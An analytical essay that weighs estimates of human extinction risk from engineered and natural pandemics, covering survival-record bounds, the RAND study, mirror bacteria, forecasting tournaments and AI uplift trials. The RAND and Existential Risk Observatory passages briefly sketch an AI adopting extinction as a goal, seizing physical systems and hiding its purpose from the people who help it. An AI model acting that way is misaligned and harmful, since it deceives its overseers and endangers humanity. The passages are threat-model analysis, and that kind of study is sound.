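Thorstad has less support for his claim that most experts are deeply sceptical. One reader found that an earlier essay in the series based this claim on two papers with seven authors between them, plus a panel of four experts that one of those authors had assembled. Another pointed out that he cited skilled amateurs lowering their estimates of the risk in a forecasting tournament, but didn't mention that the specialists had raised theirs. Those specialists may not be typical, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting. So nobody has good evidence of what most biologists think.

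The rarity of attacks is a better argument for the sceptics. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that successful biological attacks are very rare and that the people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise or resources. AI could provide some of what they lack. But the record of attacks, like the arguments about access, helps estimate how often somebody will try, not how bad the worst attempt could be.

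### Why the details stay secret

Thorstad complains that he struggled to get effective altruists to tell him what the threat is supposed to be. Many people who work on biosecurity refuse to discuss this in public because they fear somebody might use the information.

Bakerlee and Alexanian, in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (2024), explain to students the reasoning for not publishing some biological dangers. A weakness in human biology is much harder to fix than a flaw in software, which a programmer can usually repair. Publishing the weakness may bring little benefit, because the best defences, such as cleaner air and protective equipment, work against many threats and are worth having anyway. Secrecy is also easily broken, because if 25 people independently discover the same danger, one can make it public permanently even if the other 24 keep quiet.

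They give a made-up example of the cost. Suppose one threat accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and that somebody will publicise it in ten years whatever happens. Publicising it today means 30 years of exposure instead of 20, which is half as much again:

5% × 0.5 = 2.5%

Publication would raise the existing risk of a global biological catastrophe by 2.5%, so a total risk of 4% would become 4.1%. Bakerlee and Alexanian overstate this by describing it as an increase of 2.5 percentage points. How large the increase is depends on the total risk, which is disputed.

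Their reasons for caution are still sensible, but outsiders can't tell from their silence whether the hidden case is strong or weak. Anyone who hasn't seen the details has reason to take the warnings seriously as informed opinion, but not to treat them as proof. A panel of independent scientists with security clearance could examine the case without publishing it, which would help more than another survey of opinions.

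### Why long survival limits only natural risk

One strong argument about extinction needs no secret information. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, so natural causes cannot be very likely to wipe them out in any given year.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this into numbers. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, then

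chance of surviving t years = exp(−μt)

where μ is the yearly risk. With a μ of 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so a risk that high is almost impossible to square with the fact that people are here. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is about 10%. That would be a little lucky but not astonishing, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard the true risk as probably lower still. A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.1% per century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, some 2 million years ago, makes the limit ten times as strict.

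Nobody could do this calculation if humans had died out, so the risk may have been high and our ancestors lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which humans need some time to develop science. If extinction were very likely each year, the rare species that developed science would usually have done so early, before disaster struck, and its scientists would look back on a shorter past than ours. In the simplest model, correcting for this effect changes the limit by less than a factor of two. The argument fails only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time of close to 200,000 years, which the researchers find implausible. Their limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals and of earlier human species.

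The argument covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen, and the risk from disease may have risen. Our ancestors lived in scattered groups, and a disease that might once have killed only one group can now cross an ocean in a day. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the historical limit allows, and up to 870 times under the strictest version of that limit. That seems unlikely, especially as medicine has improved.

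The argument from humanity's long survival puts no upper limit on the risk from engineered pathogens, because earlier generations never faced them. Without that limit, the risk is unknown, but not necessarily high. Even for natural disease, the argument only limits the risk of extinction. Humans could have survived many pandemics that killed half the species, and the survival record would be just as long.

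### The RAND study

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to die out. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarises it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team thought that even a war using every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors, but they judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat because a deliberate attack could probably reach a lethality close to 100%. The main obstacle they identified was that some communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, and an attacker would have to reach them too.

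"Close to 100%" can still leave a lot of people. Vermeer's example is a pathogen that kills 99.99%:

8.3 billion × 0.0001 = 830,000 survivors

The table shows how quickly the required share rises as the number of survivors falls.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Survivors in a city of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million | 1 million |
| 99% | 83 million | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 1,000 |
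| 99.99995% | About 4,000 | 5 |

Vermeer's calculation also assumes that everyone catches the disease. If a share q of the population never does, then

survivors = population × [q + (1 − q) × (1 − IFR)]

If one person in a thousand lives somewhere the disease never reaches, 8.3 million people survive even if it kills everyone it infects. That is ten times as many survivors as in Vermeer's example. Isolation therefore protects the species far better than the chance that a few infected people recover.

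Isolation has worked before. American Samoa kept out the 1918 influenza, and several Pacific nations had no widespread COVID-19 until 2022. But those places could still trade with a functioning outside world. In a far worse pandemic, an island might have to manage for years without imported fuel, medicine or spare parts, and might have to turn away refugees. Many communities could fish and farm well enough to survive, and they would need to stay isolated only until the disease ran out of people to infect elsewhere. If the disease persisted in animals, these communities could be in danger for much longer.

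The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society collapsed. The last condition matters most for disease, because the final survivors would be the hardest people to reach.

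In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, objects that an AI would not need to kill everyone at once. It compares this with the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, to surrender. Once in control, the AI could take as long as it liked over everything else. That may be a good objection to RAND's conclusion about AI, but it largely concedes that a pandemic alone would not kill everyone. In this argument, a pandemic is a way of winning a war, and something else would have to kill the survivors.

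RAND's judgement about lethality is also hard to check, because Vermeer understandably gives the conclusion without the evidence. The study therefore offers a careful opinion more than data, but that opinion carries some weight because the team expected to reach the opposite answer.

### How many survivors a species needs

Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Research on animals supports a similar number. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) pooled published estimates of how large a population must be to have a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. The median across 212 species was 4,169. Most of those species cannot store food, build shelters or plan ahead, so people might manage with fewer.

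Very small groups have sometimes grown into lasting populations. Fewer than 30 settlers, mutineers from HMS *Bounty* and their Polynesian companions, landed on Pitcairn Island in 1790. Most of the men soon killed one another, yet by 1856 the island had almost 200 inhabitants. But they had fertile land, a warm climate and occasional visits from ships. We can also infer little about the odds from one success, because small groups that died out on remote islands seldom left anyone to describe it.

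Our ancestors may have survived a similar population collapse. Hu and colleagues (2023) inferred from modern genomes that the population ancestral to all living humans fell to about 1,280 breeding adults around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for over 100,000 years. Other geneticists dispute this and think the method could have produced the pattern.

The chance of rebuilding would depend on where the survivors were as well as how many there were. If a disease killed 99.99% of people everywhere, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor. The 830,000 survivors worldwide would be mostly strangers who would first have to find one another. Many would be too old to have children, and few would know how to grow food without machinery. A thousand islanders who had kept the disease out would still have their families, boats and gardens, and might have a better chance of rebuilding than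 a much larger number of scattered people.

### If essential workers stay at home

Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) argue in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* that if a disease were frightening enough, the people who run food, water and power supplies might stop coming to work. Those systems depend on one another. Water pumps need electricity, power stations need fuel deliveries, and the drivers who make those deliveries need food. 80,000 Hours warns that in a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, many essential workers might stay at home, leading to food shortages and understaffed hospitals.

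COVID-19 put some strain on these systems but didn't break them. Sickness absence in England's National Health Service reached 6.2% in April 2020, a record at the time. That spring, outbreaks closed so many American slaughterhouses that pork production briefly fell by roughly 40%, but most plants reopened within weeks. New York's electricity grid operator had a team of control-room staff live on site.

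COVID-19 showed that essential services can cope with modest absence for a long time. It is much weaker evidence about a deadlier disease, because workers would be in far more danger. At an IFR of 50%, an infected 30-year-old would be almost 900 times as likely to die as one who caught COVID-19 before vaccines. In a survey by Balicer and colleagues (2006), nearly half of the staff in three Maryland health departments said they would probably not report for work in an influenza pandemic. Most health workers did turn up in 2020, so people may be braver than they predict, or COVID-19 may have been less frightening than the pandemic the staff had imagined.

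Liberia's government and food supply did not collapse during the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, despite the disease's high fatality rate. Ebola killed about 8% of the country's doctors, nurses and midwives. Many clinics closed, and people died of malaria and in childbirth for lack of care, but some health workers kept working despite the danger. However, Ebola infected only about one Liberian in 400, and foreign aid arrived on a large scale, whereas a global pandemic would leave no unaffected country to send aid.

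The Black Death is the closest historical test of how societies cope with mass death. Towns still collected taxes and held courts, but most medieval Europeans grew food within walking distance of home and drew water from wells. Today more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, many of which could not feed themselves for a month without deliveries. But modern societies have advantages that medieval ones lacked, including armies that can drive lorries, remote control of machinery, and enough grain in storage to cover three to four months of world use.

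Wilke expects fear to keep deaths down in a very lethal pandemic, because people would avoid one another. But people staying at home still need electricity, and the more frightening the disease is, the harder it is to find workers to run the power stations. Governments would have to equip a small essential workforce well enough to keep it safe and willing to work while everyone else stayed home.

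Nobody has a reliable estimate of the fatality rate at which services would fail. The failure might also be partial, with rationed electricity and months of food shortages. A complete failure lasting a year could plausibly kill billions, since the world fed fewer than a billion people before industrial farming and transport. It would be much less likely to kill everyone, because hundreds of millions of people still live mainly on what they grow, herd or catch, and they would be the least affected by blackouts in distant cities.

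### Mirror bacteria

Herd immunity and isolation both protect people by interrupting the spread of infection from person to person. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, warned about a possible organism that might infect people without spreading between them.

Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. DNA is right-handed, and cells build proteins from left-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. No mirror bacterium is known to exist in nature, and nobody has made one. The group, which included several people who had been working towards mirror cells, concluded that mirror bacteria might get past the immune defences of people, animals and plants, have few natural predators, and spread through the environment. 80,000 Hours quotes one member as saying "any exposure to contaminated dust or soil could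 be fatal."

If that is right, herd immunity would not limit the attack rate, because each person's risk would depend on the soil and not on how many other people were infectious:

chance of infection after t years = 1 − exp(−λt)

where λ is the yearly rate at which a person picks up an infection from their surroundings. If λ were 0.05, about 63% of people would be infected within 20 years, however many of their neighbours were immune. There is a familiar example in tetanus. The bacterium that causes it lives in soil and does not pass from person to person, so vaccinating a whole village does nothing for the one resident who refuses. That resident needs a vaccine of their own.

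Islands might also lose much of their advantage against mirror bacteria, because closing borders would stop travellers but not wildlife or windblown dust carrying the bacteria. If crops and livestock were also vulnerable, hunger could kill people who had avoided or survived infection. Because of this combination, some researchers regard mirror bacteria as a more credible extinction risk than any virus.

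The warning is nevertheless a prediction, since mirror bacteria have never existed. It is based on experiments with mirror molecules and on what happens to people with severe immune deficiencies, and nobody can test it directly without making the bacteria. It is especially uncertain how well they would grow outside a laboratory. If they grew poorly, or if some immune defences still worked, they might be only a local hazard or do no harm.

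Critics mostly question how urgent the problem is and how far restrictions should go. Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, doubted that anyone would make a mirror organism soon, and compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, a leading researcher on mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is very far off, and that broad limits could hold back useful work on drugs. The scientists who issued the warning also want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, so the disagreement is largely about which research to restrict.

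Scientists originally thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. 80,000 Hours now says they might be closer, and some biologists worry that AI could speed up their development. Scientists met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the danger, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. A moratorium is more likely to work for mirror bacteria than for most biological threats, because they don't exist in nature, few laboratories have the skills to work towards them, and many of the people with those skills have said they don't want to.

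## What probabilities do forecasters and risk models give?

Published estimates of the risk that an engineered pandemic poses to humanity's survival this century run from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 600,000. Each combines two numbers that people often confuse, the chance of an outbreak and the number of people it would kill:

chance of extinction = chance of an outbreak × chance that the outbreak kills everyone

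Two forecasters can both put the risk of extinction at 1% while disagreeing about how likely an outbreak is and how likely it would be to kill everyone. One might think an outbreak is 50% likely and would have a 2% chance of killing everyone, while the other thinks it is 2% likely and would have a 50% chance. Immunity, isolation and vaccines are reasons to doubt the second forecaster's 50%. They have little bearing on how often somebody will cause an outbreak, but some forecasts count only outbreaks above a certain death toll, and early containment can keep an outbreak below it.

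### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts, 14 of them on biological risk. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which participants first made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

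The organisers kept questions about extinction from pathogens out of those debates because they feared that discussion might spread dangerous information. They collected these forecasts in private surveys before and after the tournament, without asking for reasons. The most quoted numbers therefore come from the only part of the tournament in which participants did not debate their forecasts.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The forecasts for the deaths of more than 1% of humanity come from the main tournament, and the rest come from the private survey at the end of the tournament.

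| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
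| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen 100 times as high as the superforecasters did, but they put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity less than four times as high. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about how likely such a disaster would be to end in extinction. Dividing the medians, which is only a rough guide, suggests that the superforecasters expected extinction in about one in 80 of these disasters, and the experts in one in three. The experts' ratio seems too high given how difficult it would be for a disease to reach the last isolated communities. They may have had an answer to that, but nobody wrote down their reasons.

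For natural pathogens, the teams did record their arguments. They usually put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would mean a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Both groups gave much lower forecasts, mostly because of modern medicine. One team added that many of the worst epidemics in history struck people who had never been exposed to a disease common elsewhere. In today's connected world, a similar disaster would need a pathogen new to everyone.

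The experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, which was lower than the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes, or that the experts had other causes in mind, such as a release by an AI system. They may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

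### Who the experts were

Only seven of the 14 experts on biological risk answered the final survey, so the 1% is the fourth-highest of seven answers. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students. FRI looked for experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The 1% is best read as the opinion of a few people who take extinction seriously enough to study it. In reply to a reader's question, the organisers agreed that they had probably attracted experts who worry more than most. They expected the group to be more concerned than, for example, people attending a global health security conference. They warned that it was not representative, and said it was unclear what a representative sample of such experts would look like.

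Superforecasters have a better track record, but it comes from questions about the next few months or years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat a simple forecast of no change. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use it to decide which group to trust about extinction.

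The superforecasters underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, but AI did reach it. If AI makes engineered outbreaks more likely, the superforecasters' 2022 estimates of pandemic risk may be too low for that reason alone. But underestimating AI progress would affect their estimate of the chance of an outbreak much more than their estimate of the chance that an outbreak would kill everyone.

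### Ord's 1 in 30

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. His estimate for engineered pandemics is about three times the tournament experts' and roughly 300 times the superforecasters', but it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction.

The wider definition could explain much of the gap between Ord's figure and the experts'. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Ord says most of the existential risk from natural pandemics comes from permanent collapse. If the same is true of engineered ones, his figure for extinction alone would be well below 1 in 30. But it would match the superforecasters' figure only if more than 99% of his risk came from collapse. That seems unlikely, since Ord also thinks civilisation would probably survive a worldwide pandemic as deadly as the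 Black Death.

Ord's 1 in 30 is a personal judgement, not a figure calculated from a model. *The Precipice* says it is meant to show "the right order of magnitude", and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* repeats that caveat. Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' can't both be right to within an order of magnitude.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that COVID-19 exposed weak institutions and that governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He is encouraged by how quickly COVID-19 vaccines were developed and by progress in air filtration and genetic monitoring, but thinks AI language models increase the risk because they enable more people to cause a pandemic. Faster vaccines and better air filtration mainly lower the expected death toll, while AI makes an outbreak more likely.

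### How Millett and Snyder-Beattie got their numbers

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three ways of estimating the risk of extinction, and described the results as initial guesses.

In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that the same people gave a 10% chance of one killing more than a billion people. They therefore seem to have thought that about one in five engineered pandemics that large would kill everyone, compared with one in a hundred natural ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that the answers were subjective and that nobody corrected for who chose to respond. Surveys like this are easy to run, but *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* finds that easier methods generally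 give poorer results.

Another approach started from a risk assessment of American research on dangerous pathogens, which put the yearly chance of an accident causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. That gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe:

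0.00016 × 0.0001 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸

0.008 × 0.0001 = 8 × 10⁻⁷

The result is a yearly risk of between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million. The chance of a pandemic comes from a detailed study of laboratory accidents, but the 1 in 10,000 share, which has to account for immunity, medicine and isolation, is "somewhat arbitrary" in the paper's words. If the true share were 1 in 100, the risk would be 100 times as high.

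Their remaining approach used a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Earlier research had found that for terrorism with chemical or biological weapons,

chance that an attack kills more than x people = x^(−0.5)

so an attack with ten times the deaths is about a third as likely. For 5 billion deaths, the formula gives about 1 in 70,000. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of those killing more than 5 billion people eventually lead to extinction, the risk is about 1 in 700,000 a year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 1 in 2 million.

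| Estimate for engineered pandemics | Outcome | Risk over roughly a century |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 3.3% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | 2% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 0.01% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Extinction | 0.014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, warfare | Extinction | 0.005% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research | Existential catastrophe | 0.00016% to 0.008% |

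The power-law estimate for terrorism agrees well with the superforecasters' estimate, but this is weak support for either, because the power-law result is so sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5, an attack killing 5 billion people would be nine times less likely, and with 0.4 it would be nine times more likely. The attacks on record are too few and too small to estimate the exponent that precisely. In one list that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents killed anyone. It killed five people, so estimating the probability of 5 billion deaths means extending the curve a billionfold.

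It also assumes that the same process produces small and enormous death tolls. The attack that killed five people used a disease that does not normally spread from person to person, so the number of deaths depended on how many people the attacker reached. In a pandemic, the number of deaths depends mostly on how far the disease spreads by itself. The true curve could therefore be flatter than the power law in some places and much steeper in others. The formula also doesn't include the size of the world's population, so it gives a positive chance of an attack killing 100 billion people.

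Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider their models conservative because they leave out future advances in biotechnology. They also argue that uncertainty is no comfort when an estimate is very low. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

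The arithmetic is right and is a good reason not to treat their lowest figures as safe. But nearly all of the answer now comes from the one-in-a-thousand figure, which needs its own evidence.

### What past epidemics imply

Epidemics have killed far more people than biological attacks, so their history is a better basis for a curve relating severity to probability. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, 2021) found that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its severity rises, which makes extreme epidemics relatively likely.

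It is tempting to extend that curve to extinction. If X is the share of humanity that epidemics kill in a year, a power law has the form

chance that X is greater than x = (m/x)^α

where m and α come from fitting the curve to the worst years on record. Extinction within a year means x = 1, so its yearly chance is m^α. The table shows what happens with epidemic deaths from 1500 to 2023, after an upward adjustment for deaths missing from early records.

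| Years included in the fit | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Those in which at least 0.2% of humanity died | 1 in 4,900 |
| Those in which at least 1.3% died | 1 in 1,200 |
| Those in which at least 7.3% died | 1 in 1 million |
| Only the two worst, 1519 and 1520 | 1 in 7 × 10³³ |

A method is unreliable if dropping some of the milder years changes its answer this much. The highest estimates also conflict with humanity's long survival, since 1 in 1,200 is more than ten times the yearly risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nearly ruled out.

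The worst years in the data also come from the epidemics in the Americas after 1492, which are a poor guide to today's connected world. A power law that bends downwards at the high end seems to fit better, because one without the bend predicts more pandemics as severe as COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza than occurred. The bend would also make the estimated probability of extinction much lower. But counting deaths year by year understates pandemics that last several years, and the record contains no pandemic known to have been engineered.

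Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that even the natural risk is less certain than many people assume. The paper disputes other researchers' inference that natural pandemics killing hundreds of millions must be rare because history contains so few. Manheim argues that historical records are a biased sample, since, for example, a community destroyed by disease was less likely to leave a written account. Manheim adds that the risk changes over time. Travel and farming, for instance, now bring people into contact with pathogens in new ways. Marani estimates that environmental change could as much as triple the yearly probability of extreme epidemics in the coming decades.

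These objections do little to weaken Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit on the risk of extinction, because that limit doesn't depend on written records. But Manheim is right that the historical record gives only a rough idea of how often to expect pandemics that kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Expected deaths from a typical engineered outbreak

Most risk models cover disasters much smaller than extinction. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, estimates how many people would die if an individual or very small group started an epidemic that killed at least 10,000. The central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

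No such epidemic has happened, so Righetti used natural ones as a guide. Most of the methods he compared gave averages of 1 to 4.5 million deaths. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore comes from a small chance of an enormous epidemic, for which there is the least evidence.

Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% and published an estimate of about 2,000 deaths a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000. The estimate is the middle result of many simulations with varied inputs, so it differs from the 3,750 given by multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model also arrived at about 2,000, with a wider range. An average of 2,000 deaths a year would in practice mean centuries with no deaths, then millions within a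 year or two.

The top of Righetti's range, 10 million deaths, is only 0.12% of humanity. He chose the range by looking at natural epidemics, and people who fear engineered pathogens deny that they would resemble natural ones, so the range isn't evidence that an engineered pathogen could not kill more. His survey is slightly more informative. Forecasters, and especially experts, thought a human-caused epidemic was much less likely to kill over 100 million people than the historical curve implies. Righetti suggests this may be because they think such a pathogen would be very hard to design. However, they had seen some of the historical estimates before answering, so he treats their answers as a check on his figures, not as independent evidence.

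### How AI changes the forecasts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert gave 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the laboratory test that Noah Smith cites. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025.

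In a scenario where AI gave half of non-experts advanced laboratory skills, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

This group of experts was larger and more varied than the seven in the tournament's final survey, and its baseline helps to interpret the tournament forecasts. If the chance stayed at 0.3% a year until 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 20%. About one in 20 of these epidemics would then have to kill everyone for the risk of extinction to be 1%, or one in 2,000 for it to be 0.01%.

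FRI published an update in 2026, after a trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants were randomly assigned to have access to AI models from mid-2025 or only to the internet. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group completed three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The forecasters' median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% without, and virologists overestimated the success rates most.

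After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who replied again lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people but did at least $1 trillion of damage. If a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecast would be 0.7%. AI has advanced a lot since mid-2025, so the 0.2% estimate may already be out of date.

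Those surveys show how AI changes the chance of crossing a threshold of deaths or damage, but almost nothing about the toll beyond it, since an epidemic that kills 100,000 people counts the same as one that kills a billion. If the mix of mild and severe outbreaks stayed the same, a fivefold rise in the chance of an outbreak would make extinction five times as likely. But AI could change that mix by helping people do more harm or by helping others make vaccines sooner.

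Righetti does estimate the toll separately. In one scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the toll of a single epidemic stays at 2.5 million. In a more advanced scenario, the chance rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the toll of an epidemic rises to 10 million (range 0.1 to 100 million) and expected deaths to about 50,000 a year. The larger toll is Righetti's own judgement, though he found it roughly agreed with answers to FRI's survey.
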